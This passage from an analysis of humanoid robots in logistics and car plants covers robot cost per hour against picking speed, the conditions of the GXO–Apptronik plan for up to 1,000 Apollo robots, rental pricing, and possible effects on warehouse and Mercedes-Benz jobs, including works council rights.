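At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, $100,000 is about €87,000. The cost per hour depends on how long the robot works. The first three rows of the table are based on 250 working days a year, and the table uses the earlier assumptions about people and repairs.

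| Schedule | Hours a year | Robot cost per hour | Picks per hour to match a person, 4% need repair | Picks per hour, 0.4% need repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 2,000 | €43 | 544 | 340 |
| Two shifts | 4,000 | €22 | 272 | 170 |
| Three shifts | 6,000 | €14 | 181 | 113 |
| 22 hours a day, every day | 8,030 | €11 | 135 | 85 |

€15 an hour is realistic only if the robot works almost around the clock on weekdays. If it works only one shift a day, it costs more per hour than the worker it is supposed to help. G2's pace of about 285 tasks an hour would be just enough for two shifts, even with 4% of picks needing repair. Figure 02's average of 72 parts an hour would not be enough in any row. The jobs differ too much to settle anything about Apollo 2, but the range shows how much depends on its hourly pace, which DeepMind left out.

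Today's rental prices may change. In 2025, Agility had revenue of $1.8 million and an operating loss of nearly $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $174,362. Large-scale production should make each robot cheaper to build, but a maker with losses like these might have to raise prices once customers depend on its robots.

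### How GXO limits its risk

On 12 November 2026, two days after DeepMind's announcement, GXO and Apptronik made public a plan to use up to 1,000 Apollo robots in warehouses over four years. Nexithon Technologies describes the document as a letter of intent, and the deployment of most of the robots depends on results that don't exist yet. "Commitment" is therefore too strong a word in *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids* (Koetsier, 2026), which calls the plan one of the largest commitments to humanoids in logistics.

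Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the companies will test Apollo in working warehouses from 2027, on tasks such as picking, packing, sorting and moving totes. They will measure each use against agreed productivity, safety and operational targets. If the robots meet them, the first regular deployment will follow in North America in late 2027. GXO can therefore accept Apollo for moving totes but reject it for packing, or deploy far fewer than 1,000 robots.

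GXO also plans to rent the robots instead of buying them, an arrangement the industry calls robots-as-a-service. This spares it the purchase price and the risk of owning an outdated model in two years. But if GXO pays by the hour, a robot working at half the expected speed still costs it twice as much per part. If it pays per pick, Apptronik bears the loss and has a strong reason to make the robot faster. At 13 cents a pick, for instance, a robot making 100 picks an hour would earn Apptronik €13 an hour. The companies haven't published the price or the basis for payment.

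*GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026) reports that GXO was running pilots with five humanoid makers, using robots on legs and on wheels. GXO has carried out more than 45 humanoid pilots, according to Koetsier, but its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says they haven't produced a full return on investment. He expects one in a couple of years.

GXO's experience with Digit suggests that the steps after a trial can take years. More than two years after signing the commercial agreement, GXO had three of the robots in Flowery Branch. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Digit will start work in North Carolina and Tennessee early in 2027. A customer's decision to add more robots after years of watching them work is good evidence that they are useful, and probably better evidence than a success rate. Mercedes-Benz hasn't announced an order for Apollo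 2 or any targets that would lead to one. If it does place an order, the conditions could reveal a lot about how the bracket trial went.

### What the robots could mean for jobs

Mercedes-Benz presents humanoids as help for its staff. In 2024, Burzer, then its production chief, said the company wanted to see whether robots could fill labour gaps in low-skill, repetitive and physically demanding work. Moving brackets from a bin to a tray fits that description.

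Other companies make much the same case. Kelleher told Brady that he isn't trying to replace GXO's 150,000 employees. He said a quarter of warehouse staff leave each year and GXO can't find enough new ones. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told investors that older workers are retiring and younger people don't want such jobs (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Carmakers add that the robots will create skilled maintenance jobs. All of these companies have a reason to emphasize vacancies over layoffs, but high staff turnover does make it easier to bring in robots without dismissing anyone.

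Labour representatives fear that automation will mean fewer workers, according to Carscoops, and the cost model's assumptions suggest that they may be right. A robot that makes 100 picks an hour and fails on 4% of them takes up eight minutes of a worker's time each hour. Two workers could look after 15 robots, which would make 1,500 picks an hour, as many as five people. Three of the five picking jobs would disappear. Yet the robots and their two helpers would cost €305 an hour, compared with €200 for five pickers, so a plant with enough applicants would have no financial reason to switch. At 200 picks an hour, the robots and their helpers would cost less than the pickers they replaced, and more jobs would be at stake.

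The sharpest conflict so far has been at Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics and wants its robots to organize parts for human assembly workers. According to a July 2026 Carscoops headline, Hyundai workers went on strike to stop the robot maker.

Neither the Mercedes-Benz works council, which represents the employees in Germany, nor the union IG Metall appears to have commented publicly on the bracket trial. The works council would have a say in any wider use, because German employers must inform works councils about planned technical equipment, including AI, and need their agreement before introducing devices that can monitor staff. A robot with cameras at a station where people collect trays is probably such a device. Hungarian employers must ask the works council's opinion on new technology but don't need its consent.

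Mercedes-Benz and its German works council agreed in 2025 to largely rule out compulsory redundancies until the end of 2034, so these are unlikely to be the first effect of the robots in Sindelfingen. The company could still leave jobs unfilled when people retire or move to other work. Carmakers often hire outside logistics companies to prepare parts for the line, and the agreement doesn't protect those companies' employees.
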